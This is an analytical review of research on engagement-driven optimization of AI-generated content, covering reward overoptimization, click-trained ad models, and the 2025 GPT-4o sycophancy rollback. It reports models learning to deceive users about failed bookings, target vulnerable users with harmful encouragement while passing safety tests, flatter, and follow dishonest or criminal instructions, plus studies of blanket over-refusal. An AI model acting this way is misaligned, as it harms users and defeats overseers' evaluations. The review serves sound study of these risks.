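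The contrast between a fixed pool of content and a changing one also fades over time. In the creator game of Immorlica and colleagues, ranking by engagement changes what creators make, so a recommender's pool changes too. The lasting difference is that many creators have to change their own work, which some may refuse to do, whereas an assistant's developer makes the change alone. To that extent the arithmetic supports the concentration claim, although it doesn't show how bad the resulting replies will be.

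### When the reward is slightly wrong

A reward model is trained to predict human approval, but it makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it can learn to exploit them. To study this cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized a language model against the smaller models. This let them compare the smaller models' scores, which the optimization was raising, with the gold model's scores, which stood in for human judgment.

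The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score closely followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. At twice that distance, all the improvement has gone and the replies are no better than those of the starting model. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, then found that it held for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger reward models did better, and so did those trained on more comparisons.

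These were GPT-3 models, now several generations old, and the judge was also software. The rise and fall is still useful because it explains how an early trial can look good and a longer training run with the same reward can go wrong.

### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta trained AdLlama, a language model for its Text Generation tool, using clicks on Facebook ads as the reward. The tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own wording, and the advertiser decides which to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, describe the training in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

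Advertisers had already been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture and target audience. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as the better text. They then fitted a reward model in which the probability that text 1 beats text 2 is

1/(1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

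A text that scores one point higher should therefore win 73 percent of the time. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers used this rather weak predictor to train a version of Llama 2, Meta's openly released language model. They applied the usual KL penalty and added a length penalty because the ads tended to get too long.

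The paper came out in July 2025, but the trial ran from February to April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that imitated a curated set of ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 percent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views, though the standard error is compatible with an increase of anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its wording.

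This is good evidence that training on engagement works outside the laboratory, even when the reward model is only slightly better than chance. It is not evidence of harm, because Jiang and colleagues counted clicks, views and ads and did not check whether the new text was more misleading. They say that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to make a good training signal. Meta also still relied on human creators. The model learned from ads that people wrote and clicked on, and an advertiser had to approve each text before anyone else saw it.

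### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the harm that Meta's trial did not measure. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

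A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought about each message.

Training generally made the messages more popular. With text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's posts 57.5 percent of the time. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of bad behavior. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

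| Behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

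Nine of the ten rates went up. One trained model wrote that a phone-style watch case was silicone, which was not in the product description. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. In the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points in sales, misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.41 percent, a relative increase of 5.7 percent. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and disinformation. Their largest figure, a 188.6 percent increase in social media disinformation, does come from a single model, Qwen. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular.

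Qwen's sales pitches don't fit well with the idea of a bargain, in which a model trades accuracy for sales. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on the winning messages, its sales barely increased, but misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Something about the additional training may have made the model less accurate without making it more competitive. Comparing it with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of additional training from the effect of selecting winning messages.

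They also asked people to compare 925 pairs of sales descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520. So the simulated shoppers' preferences carried over to people, at least for sales. The experiment is reasonable evidence that rewarding popularity can make a model less honest, but most of the increases are small and the exception is too large to ignore.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

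*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of persuasion and accuracy. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to language models that were trying to change their minds on political issues.

One part of the study used selection instead of training the model that wrote the replies. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Under the formula above, selection can move each reply by no more than about 1.6 nats with 12 candidates, or 2.0 nats with 20.

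With open Llama models, this selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller of the two models shifted opinion by about 9 points, up from about 6, which matched a far larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o. Training directly on about 9,000 persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion and made claims more accurate.

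The inaccurate claims were probably a side effect of persuasion, since the most persuasive replies contained more facts and figures, some of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rewarding a chatbot for changing minds could therefore make it less accurate, even though the false claims themselves did not help it persuade people.

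Selection had a much smaller effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively, adding an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models give more consistent replies, which leaves less variety to choose from.

The experiment also complicates the concentration claim. The optimization pressure came from a separate reward model that ranked finished candidate responses, and the weights of the model writing them never changed. A developer can put a generative assistant under considerable pressure this way, and anyone who examined only the writing model would miss it.

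### Learning whom to flatter

A click-through rate averages over many users, while an assistant's feedback comes from the person in the conversation, whose messages may reveal what they would like to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with that information.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and then ran another round.

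In one setting, users were tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence, and approved of replies that supported the temptation. Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage such behavior. In another, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without their knowledge. They gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

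The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so these results are not very surprising. In their next, more important experiment, they changed the first setting so that only 2 percent of users rated encouragement highly, while the other 98 percent preferred sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior among the 2 percent and behaved properly with everyone else. In the main version, the vulnerable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them without those hints.

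The formula for the optimum helps explain this result because it applies to each prompt separately. A model can become almost certain to flatter one kind of user without changing what it says to another. Feedback from a majority with good judgement therefore doesn't stop the model from flattering a minority with bad judgement, provided the model can distinguish the two groups. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since a model usually has no information about the rater and can only use weaknesses that most raters share.

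The same harmful behavior appeared in larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights. But no real people took part, and the researchers concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. In that setting, users who took harmful advice had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. The researchers' argument depends only on a small minority of real users rewarding bad advice. That seems plausible, but the study does not measure how many do, or how recognizable they would be in ordinary conversations.

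### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data.

The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

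A few days later, OpenAI gave a second, more complicated explanation. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes. The episode is therefore fair evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up button contributed.

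The failure of OpenAI's tests to catch the model's sycophancy is better documented. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were bound to look favorable if people enjoyed being flattered.

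Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation. The company says this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. When one company controls the update, it can spread a mistake to everyone in two days, and withdrawing it can take just one more. Facebook could have restored an old ranking formula just as quickly, but publishers would have taken longer to adapt.

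The quick fix to the system prompt is also weak evidence against a strict version of the concentration claim. The model's weights produced the flattery, but a few instructions in the prompt were apparently enough to reduce it a good deal.

### How well the countermeasures work

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard, but its results are mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

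*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that the effect of penalizing a model for departing from its starting point depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. If such errors are extremely rare ("light-tailed"), weakening the penalty can lead to replies that are as useful as we like. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some models can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the one they started from. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models, but rewards from other sources could have different errors.

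Stopping training in time can work if somebody is checking for the right problem. After a certain point in AdLlama's training, the reward kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by checking the model against a second reward model, trained on different data, and by asking people to compare a small number of ads. They then released an earlier version. Repetitive ads are easy to spot, but a second reward model trained on the same kind of feedback would help much less with a problem that users enjoy.

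Williams and colleagues tried two more ambitious remedies. In the first, they added standard safety examples until these made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem had gone away.

The second remedy was to have another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This worked better, but it failed in the booking setting. The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

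After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Both explanations set out plans but give no measurements, so they don't show whether the fixes worked. General tests may not be enough. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate users often scored about the same on public sycophancy and toxicity tests as they had before that training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared.

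All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they show what feedback can do to a model but don't measure how sycophantic the assistants of 2026 are. The weaknesses in the countermeasures are less likely to be out of date, because most of them result from training on a reward that people will give for the wrong reasons.

A developer could instead try to improve the reward. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, much as YouTube had moved from clicks to watch time and then to surveys. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term outcomes improve, since a model could then earn reward by changing what a person wants over many conversations. When they trained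 over exchanges of up to ten turns, harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attributed this to unstable training, so it is still unclear whether training on longer-term outcomes makes manipulation worse.

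## Whether human creators restrain or amplify the pressure

The concentration claim leaves open whether human creators had been weakening the optimization pressure or adding to it. They might weaken it because they have limited skill and sometimes refuse to make things they disapprove of, but they might also add to it because thousands of people looking for an audience will try more tactics than any one of them would.

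Creators' skill, their refusals, the variety of what they make, how fast they adapt, and how hard it is to correct them all affect whether they restrain or amplify the pressure. Researchers have compared people with language models directly on skill and refusal. For the other three, most of the evidence covers only one group.

### Skill

A metric that rewards persuasion does more damage when the content's creator is good at persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people who had proven skill and strong reasons to win. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

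In the first three experiments, participants rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a British policy position, before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
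| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted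 it less well. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

Unlike the debaters, the creators whose work recommenders select don't usually have to compose it in 95 seconds. Someone can spend a week collecting 37 claims for a video and then show it to a million people. The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared text. The results are strong evidence that a model out-persuades skilled people in a live text chat, which is how people use assistants. They don't show that a model's article or script would be more persuasive than the best one a creator could produce.

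A recommender can also partly make up for creators' lack of skill by promoting the best persuaders. The tournament gives a rough idea of how much this could add. Roughly the top tenth of its 1,154 initial participants went on to do 2.5 points better than the random workers, although they also had better pay and more practice. Individuals within each group seem to have differed little. Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation at about 0.7 points, and if skill follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 such people would be only about 2.3 points above average. But a platform ranks posts as well as people, and one post can do far better than its author's average.

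The fourth experiment tested behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An assistant that people talk to every day might renew the effect with each conversation, but nobody has tested that.

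The evidence on skill supports the concentration claim for conversations. To persuade a million people one at a time, a campaign used to need thousands of persuaders, most of them less skilled than these debaters, but a single model can now do the same work.

### Refusal

A creator who knows what the ranking rewards can still decline to make it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how often people and language models refuse a dishonest job. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf. Each report paid from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six, so the agent could earn its client more by lying. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people who had a financial incentive to follow them. In a second task, agents declared a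 client's earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross.

When clients asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time. The models complied about 95 percent of the time on the die-roll task and 60 percent on the tax task.

Safeguards were only partly effective. A reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly refuse to misreport the rolls, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still cheated in most cases. The most effective safeguard was a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the client's own message, but a client who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

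Other experiments by Köbis and colleagues are closer to the position of a company choosing a metric. When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. People were more willing to set a goal that would produce a lie than to lie themselves or spell out the lie for a machine. This works against restraint in both kinds of system, since Facebook's 2018 formula also set a goal without telling anyone to write angry posts.

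People also seem less likely to refuse outside the laboratory. In *Disinformation for Hire*, Cohn, Stoop and Rahman (2022) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to draw a graph of COVID-19 infections. They then offered the same workers a second job, drawing a graph of deaths that they said would go on social media. They asked some workers to draw it accurately and others to falsify the figures so that the curve looked flatter. 70 percent completed the honest job and 61 percent completed the dishonest one. After allowing for workers who would not have come back anyway, only about 13 percent turned the dishonest job down on ethical grounds. Halving the pay for the honest job deterred more people than asking for false figures did, and only 51 percent completed it.

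Cohn and colleagues also surveyed a separate group of similar workers, most of whom called the dishonest job morally unacceptable, so disapproval did not stop many people from doing it. The workers who drew the graphs believed they were doing an ordinary job, which makes this study a better guide to paid content work than one whose participants knew they were taking part in research.

How much a refusal hinders a fraudster also depends on how content spreads. If the fraudster needs a separate lie for every victim, each refusal means another search for someone willing. On a recommender, the same false graph can reach everyone, so one willing worker can be enough. At a completion rate of 61 percent, someone asking workers in turn would need to ask fewer than two on average before one agreed. Even at the lowest compliance rate in the die-roll and tax experiments, they would need to ask about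 four.

The four models in the die-roll study came out before 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication with current models. In the closest newer tests, results vary widely by model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) used a test introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which instructs models to talk users into acts such as terrorism and violence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, up from 35 percent of the time for its predecessor. On conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests.

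A model's refusals in one task are a poor guide to its behavior in another. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 12 of 16 models, acting as agents with orders to protect a company's profits, followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, though it had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports that, among more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when working in a team of agents and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. That experiment tested the influence of other agents, not obedience to a dishonest client.

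A high refusal rate does not mean that a model is exercising judgement. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75 percent of the time, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience.

All of these tests involve a request that a model could recognize and refuse. Optimization pressure usually involves no such request. Nobody told GPT-4o to flatter people, for instance. A headline writer who exaggerates for clicks at least has a chance to notice and stop, but training a model to refuse bad requests does not give it that chance.

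Even so, the evidence on refusal supports the concentration claim, because a developer's training now largely determines which requests are refused for every user, a decision thousands of creators would once have made individually. Whether users lose protection depends on the model. The February 2026 results suggest that someone seeking extreme propaganda would get less help from GPT-5.1 than from the average online worker, but more from Gemini 3 Pro.

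### Variety

Suppose each of 1,000 creators, working independently, has a 1 percent chance of finding a harmful tactic that raises engagement, and a single model has the same chance. We would expect about 10 creators to find it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 percent.

How many users see the tactic depends on how the content reaches them.

| Arrangement | Chance that anyone sees the tactic | Average share of users who see it |
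|---|---|---|
| 1,000 creators with equal audiences | 99.996% | 1% |
| 1,000 creators, with a ranker that shows everyone the most engaging item | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| One model that makes one attempt | 1% | 1% |

With equal audiences, somebody will almost certainly see the tactic, but 99 percent of users will not. With one model, the average exposure is the same, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody sees the tactic and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. A ranker that selects the most successful content is worse than either, because it will almost certainly find the one creator in a hundred who uses the tactic and show that creator's work to everyone. Variety among creators therefore protects users only if selection does not favor extreme content.

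Refusal lowers this chance only slightly unless nearly all creators refuse. If three-quarters of the creators who find the tactic refuse to use it, about the highest refusal rate in the die-roll and tax experiments, the chance that someone uses it is still 92 percent. More than 93 percent would have to refuse before the chance fell below 50 percent. Copying among creators makes a bigger difference because it reduces the number of independent attempts. If the 1,000 creators belonged to 100 groups that each followed a single idea, the chance would fall to 63 percent.

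The single model in the table is unrealistic in that nobody is optimizing it. With 1,000 independent samples during training, each with a 1 percent chance of containing the tactic, the model is just as likely as the creators to come up with it. Once there is a search for the highest score, the odds depend little on whether people or software produce the candidates. The same arithmetic applies to good ideas, so if the metric tracked what users really wanted, a thousand creators and a ranker would be an excellent way to find it.

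Researchers have studied a different danger, monoculture, in which many people or firms rely on the same system. The obvious worry is correlated failure, in which one error affects many of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions when nothing unexpected goes wrong, even if it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces.

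Suppose two firms use the same hiring algorithm, and it overlooks a good candidate 10 percent of the time. Both firms will then miss her 10 percent of the time. If each firm instead makes its own judgement and overlooks her 15 percent of the time, both will miss her only 2.25 percent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Each separate judgement is less accurate, but she gets a second chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention that hit songs and new businesses could be overlooked in the same way. They also say that a shared algorithm does not always do harm.

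Later work makes the result look less alarming. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine many separate estimates. In the hiring markets it compares, such a system did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary single algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare lost when employers rely on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets.

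Products that share only some of their parts can also fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether shared components lead different systems to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably made these shared failures worse. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it for each task. So two assistants built on one model will not necessarily make the same mistakes, and two built on different models might if they learned from the same text.

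Unlike a hiring algorithm, which chooses between candidates, an assistant generates text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence on whether models write alike. The study collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. A separate program scored how similar the replies were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. This suggests that switching to another company's assistant might not give a user much more variety.

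The similarity scores are hard to interpret, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8, so a high score partly reflects a shared topic. Shared topic doesn't explain the whole effect, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models the request for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the replies compared time to a river. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied replies, so some of the sameness comes from how people ask.

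Neither team collected replies from people, so we can't tell how much variety disappears when a model replaces human writers. People might also often compare time to a river. Human creators' work can also become less varied under pressure. In a simulation in *T-RECS* (2021), creators started with a wide range of items, but the range narrowed as they followed users' reactions. It narrowed more when the recommender promoted items by popularity or social connections.

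When a ranker promotes whatever gets the strongest reaction, a large and varied group of creators helps the system find harmful tactics. This counts against the idea that human creators dilute optimization pressure and that removing them concentrates it. Models' outputs do seem rather alike, which fits that idea, but nobody has measured whether they are more alike than the items at the top of a ranked feed.

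### Speed and correction

No study appears to have given human creators and a model the same new reward and timed how long each took to adapt. The timings of two known cases can't be compared directly because they measure different things. BuzzFeed complained to Facebook months after the January 2018 ranking change, but the content may have changed long before the complaint. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, a period that leaves out training and testing.

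The coached debaters provide some indirect evidence. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Creators rarely get such detailed feedback. Afterwards, the debaters made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was only 1 point and not statistically significant. Even expert, well-paid people may need more than a few days to learn a new way of persuading.

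Slow adaptation does not necessarily protect users, because the delay applies both when a faulty reward is introduced and when it is removed. Suppose a faulty reward is in place for ten days. A model trained on it exposes every user to its full effect for those ten days, until the developer withdraws the model.

Now suppose the fault is in a ranking formula and all creators have equal audiences. Each day, 2 percent of the creators who have not yet taken up the harmful tactic start using it, so 18 percent are using it after ten days. The company then fixes the formula, and each day 2 percent of those still using the tactic drop it. The daily shares of creators using the tactic again add up to the equivalent of ten days of use by all creators, with about nine of those days coming after the fix. The creators' delay lowers the peak and spreads the harm over a longer period, but the total is the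 same for any daily rate, as long as creators drop the tactic at the rate they took it up.

Two things could upset this balance. The company might recognize the tactic and demote existing posts that use it, which would remove most of the nine days even if no creator changed course. In that case, slow creators do protect users. But a gradual change is also harder to notice. Users complained about GPT-4o within days, when everyone's assistant changed at once. If the same shift had spread through 2 percent of creators a day, the company might have left the formula in place for much longer than ten days.

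Correcting creators is difficult because each has their own reasons for what they make. Cohn and colleagues asked 400 experienced online workers to predict what would reduce the number of people accepting the false-graph job. The workers predicted that suspending the accounts of people who did such work would help most, and that rewarding whistleblowers or reminding people of the platform's rules would help less. The researchers did not test these measures. Suspensions would also require the platform to find each offender.

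A developer can correct a hosted assistant for everyone by replacing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. It cannot do the same for an open model such as Llama, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it. Even with a hosted model, a later release can undo an improvement for all of its users. Kowal and colleagues tested a year of Gemini Pro releases in order and found that the share of harmful persuasion requests the models accepted rose and fell with no overall trend.

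The setting a developer chooses can matter as much as the model. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90 percent of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25 percent of the time when set to reason at length. The same change made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly ever attempted it in either setting. A developer can therefore sometimes greatly reduce such attempts without retraining the model, but the same fix may not work on another company's model.

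### Which parts support the claim

Skill, refusal and correction support the concentration claim. In text conversations, one model can do the work of many able persuaders. Its developer largely decides what it will refuse, and a developer that hosts the model can change or withdraw it for everyone. The evidence on skill is the strongest because the experiments compared current or fairly recent models with experts on the same task. The comparison with human refusal is older, and newer models differ so much that no single figure describes them. Correction is clearly technically possible, but the evidence that it happens quickly in practice comes largely from the GPT-4o case.

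The variety of human creators counts against the claim that they restrain the pressure, at least when a ranker rewards extremes. A feed can draw on a thousand people and still show everyone the work of the one who went furthest, so the pressure is already concentrated before anyone removes the creators. There is no direct evidence on whether human creators slow the pressure, and the arithmetic of delay suggests that such evidence would settle little unless we also knew how quickly companies notice a problem.

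Based on these findings, human creators can either restrain or amplify the pressure, depending on how many people one item can reach. Their limited skill and occasional refusals restrain it most when each user must be persuaded separately, as in canvassing or fraud. When one item can reach millions, a platform needs only one capable and willing creator, and having more creators makes it more likely that the ranker will find one.

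## Products that both select and generate

Many products now both select and generate content. In a feed of AI-made videos, for example, a model composes the clips and a ranker chooses which ones to show. People type prompts instead of filming, so a lack of skill limits them less, but they still decide what to ask for and what to post. People also write the web pages that an assistant reads before it answers.

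The table shows who does what in four kinds of product.

| Product | Who supplies the idea | What composes the item | What selects it | The metric and what it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI video feeds (Sora, Vibes) | A user who writes a prompt or alters someone's clip | The company's video model | The company's ranker | On Sora, reactions such as likes changed the ranking; Meta's launch post for Vibes names no metric |
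| Grok, the assistant built into X | A user who asks for a picture | The developer's image model | X's ranker | Engagement changes how far the picture spreads |
| AI search and shopping advice | The user asks, and outside writers supply the evidence | The assistant's language model | A search system picks pages, and the model picks products | Visibility in answers changes what outside writers publish |
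| Ordinary feeds whose creators use AI | A creator | A general-purpose model, often with the creator's edits | The platform's ranker | Engagement changes the ranking and, through it, what creators make |

In all four, a company can optimize for the metric without changing the weights of the model that generates the content. It can also train that model on the metric, as Meta did when it trained an ad-writing model on clicks, but this is a separate decision.

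### Feeds of AI-made video

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and watching short AI videos, in September 2025. A user typed a description and the Sora 2 model generated a ten-second clip, usually in under five minutes. According to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI was trying to win some of the attention, and perhaps advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

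Meta's *Introducing Vibes* describes a similar feed inside the Meta AI app. Viewers can write a prompt, start from their own material, or "remix" a clip by changing its style or music, then share the result on Instagram and Facebook. Meta says the feed becomes more personal over time but doesn't say which reactions it learns from.

Remixing probably speeds up the supply response, because anyone watching a popular clip on Sora or Vibes could make a variation in minutes without filming anything.

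OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) gives more detail about ranking. The company considered views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the author's follower count, and the user's ChatGPT history unless the user objected. It said it aimed to favor creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and it excluded low-quality posts whose main purpose was "engagement bait". These aims are sensible, but remixes are still reactions to a clip, and a cruel clip can attract as many of them as a clever one.

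OpenAI says it uses these signals to choose posts and does not mention training the video model on them. If it never trained the model on them, the optimization pressure acted on the ranker and on the people writing prompts, much as it does on YouTube.

### Blocking a clip before anyone sees it

OpenAI argued that an all-AI feed had a safety advantage because its own model made every post, so the company could "prevent unsafe or harmful content before it's made". A platform that hosts users' own videos, such as YouTube, cannot stop someone from filming a dangerous stunt.

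OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes two rounds of checks. Software first checked the prompt and refused it if it seemed to break the rules. If the prompt passed, the model made the clip, and more software examined its frames, its description and a transcript of its sound before the user received it. This second round could block a clip only after it was made, but that protects the public nearly as well as preventing it from being made. OpenAI applied stricter limits to the feed, and used further scans, user reports and human reviewers to look for anything the checks had missed.

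OpenAI tested the checks on finished videos using thousands of prompts that testers had designed to elicit unsafe videos. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then counted how many unsafe videos the checks caught. They caught 95.1 percent for violence and gore and 99.7 percent for self-harm, with the other categories in between. The self-harm check also blocked 5.4 percent of harmless videos, the highest rate of any category.

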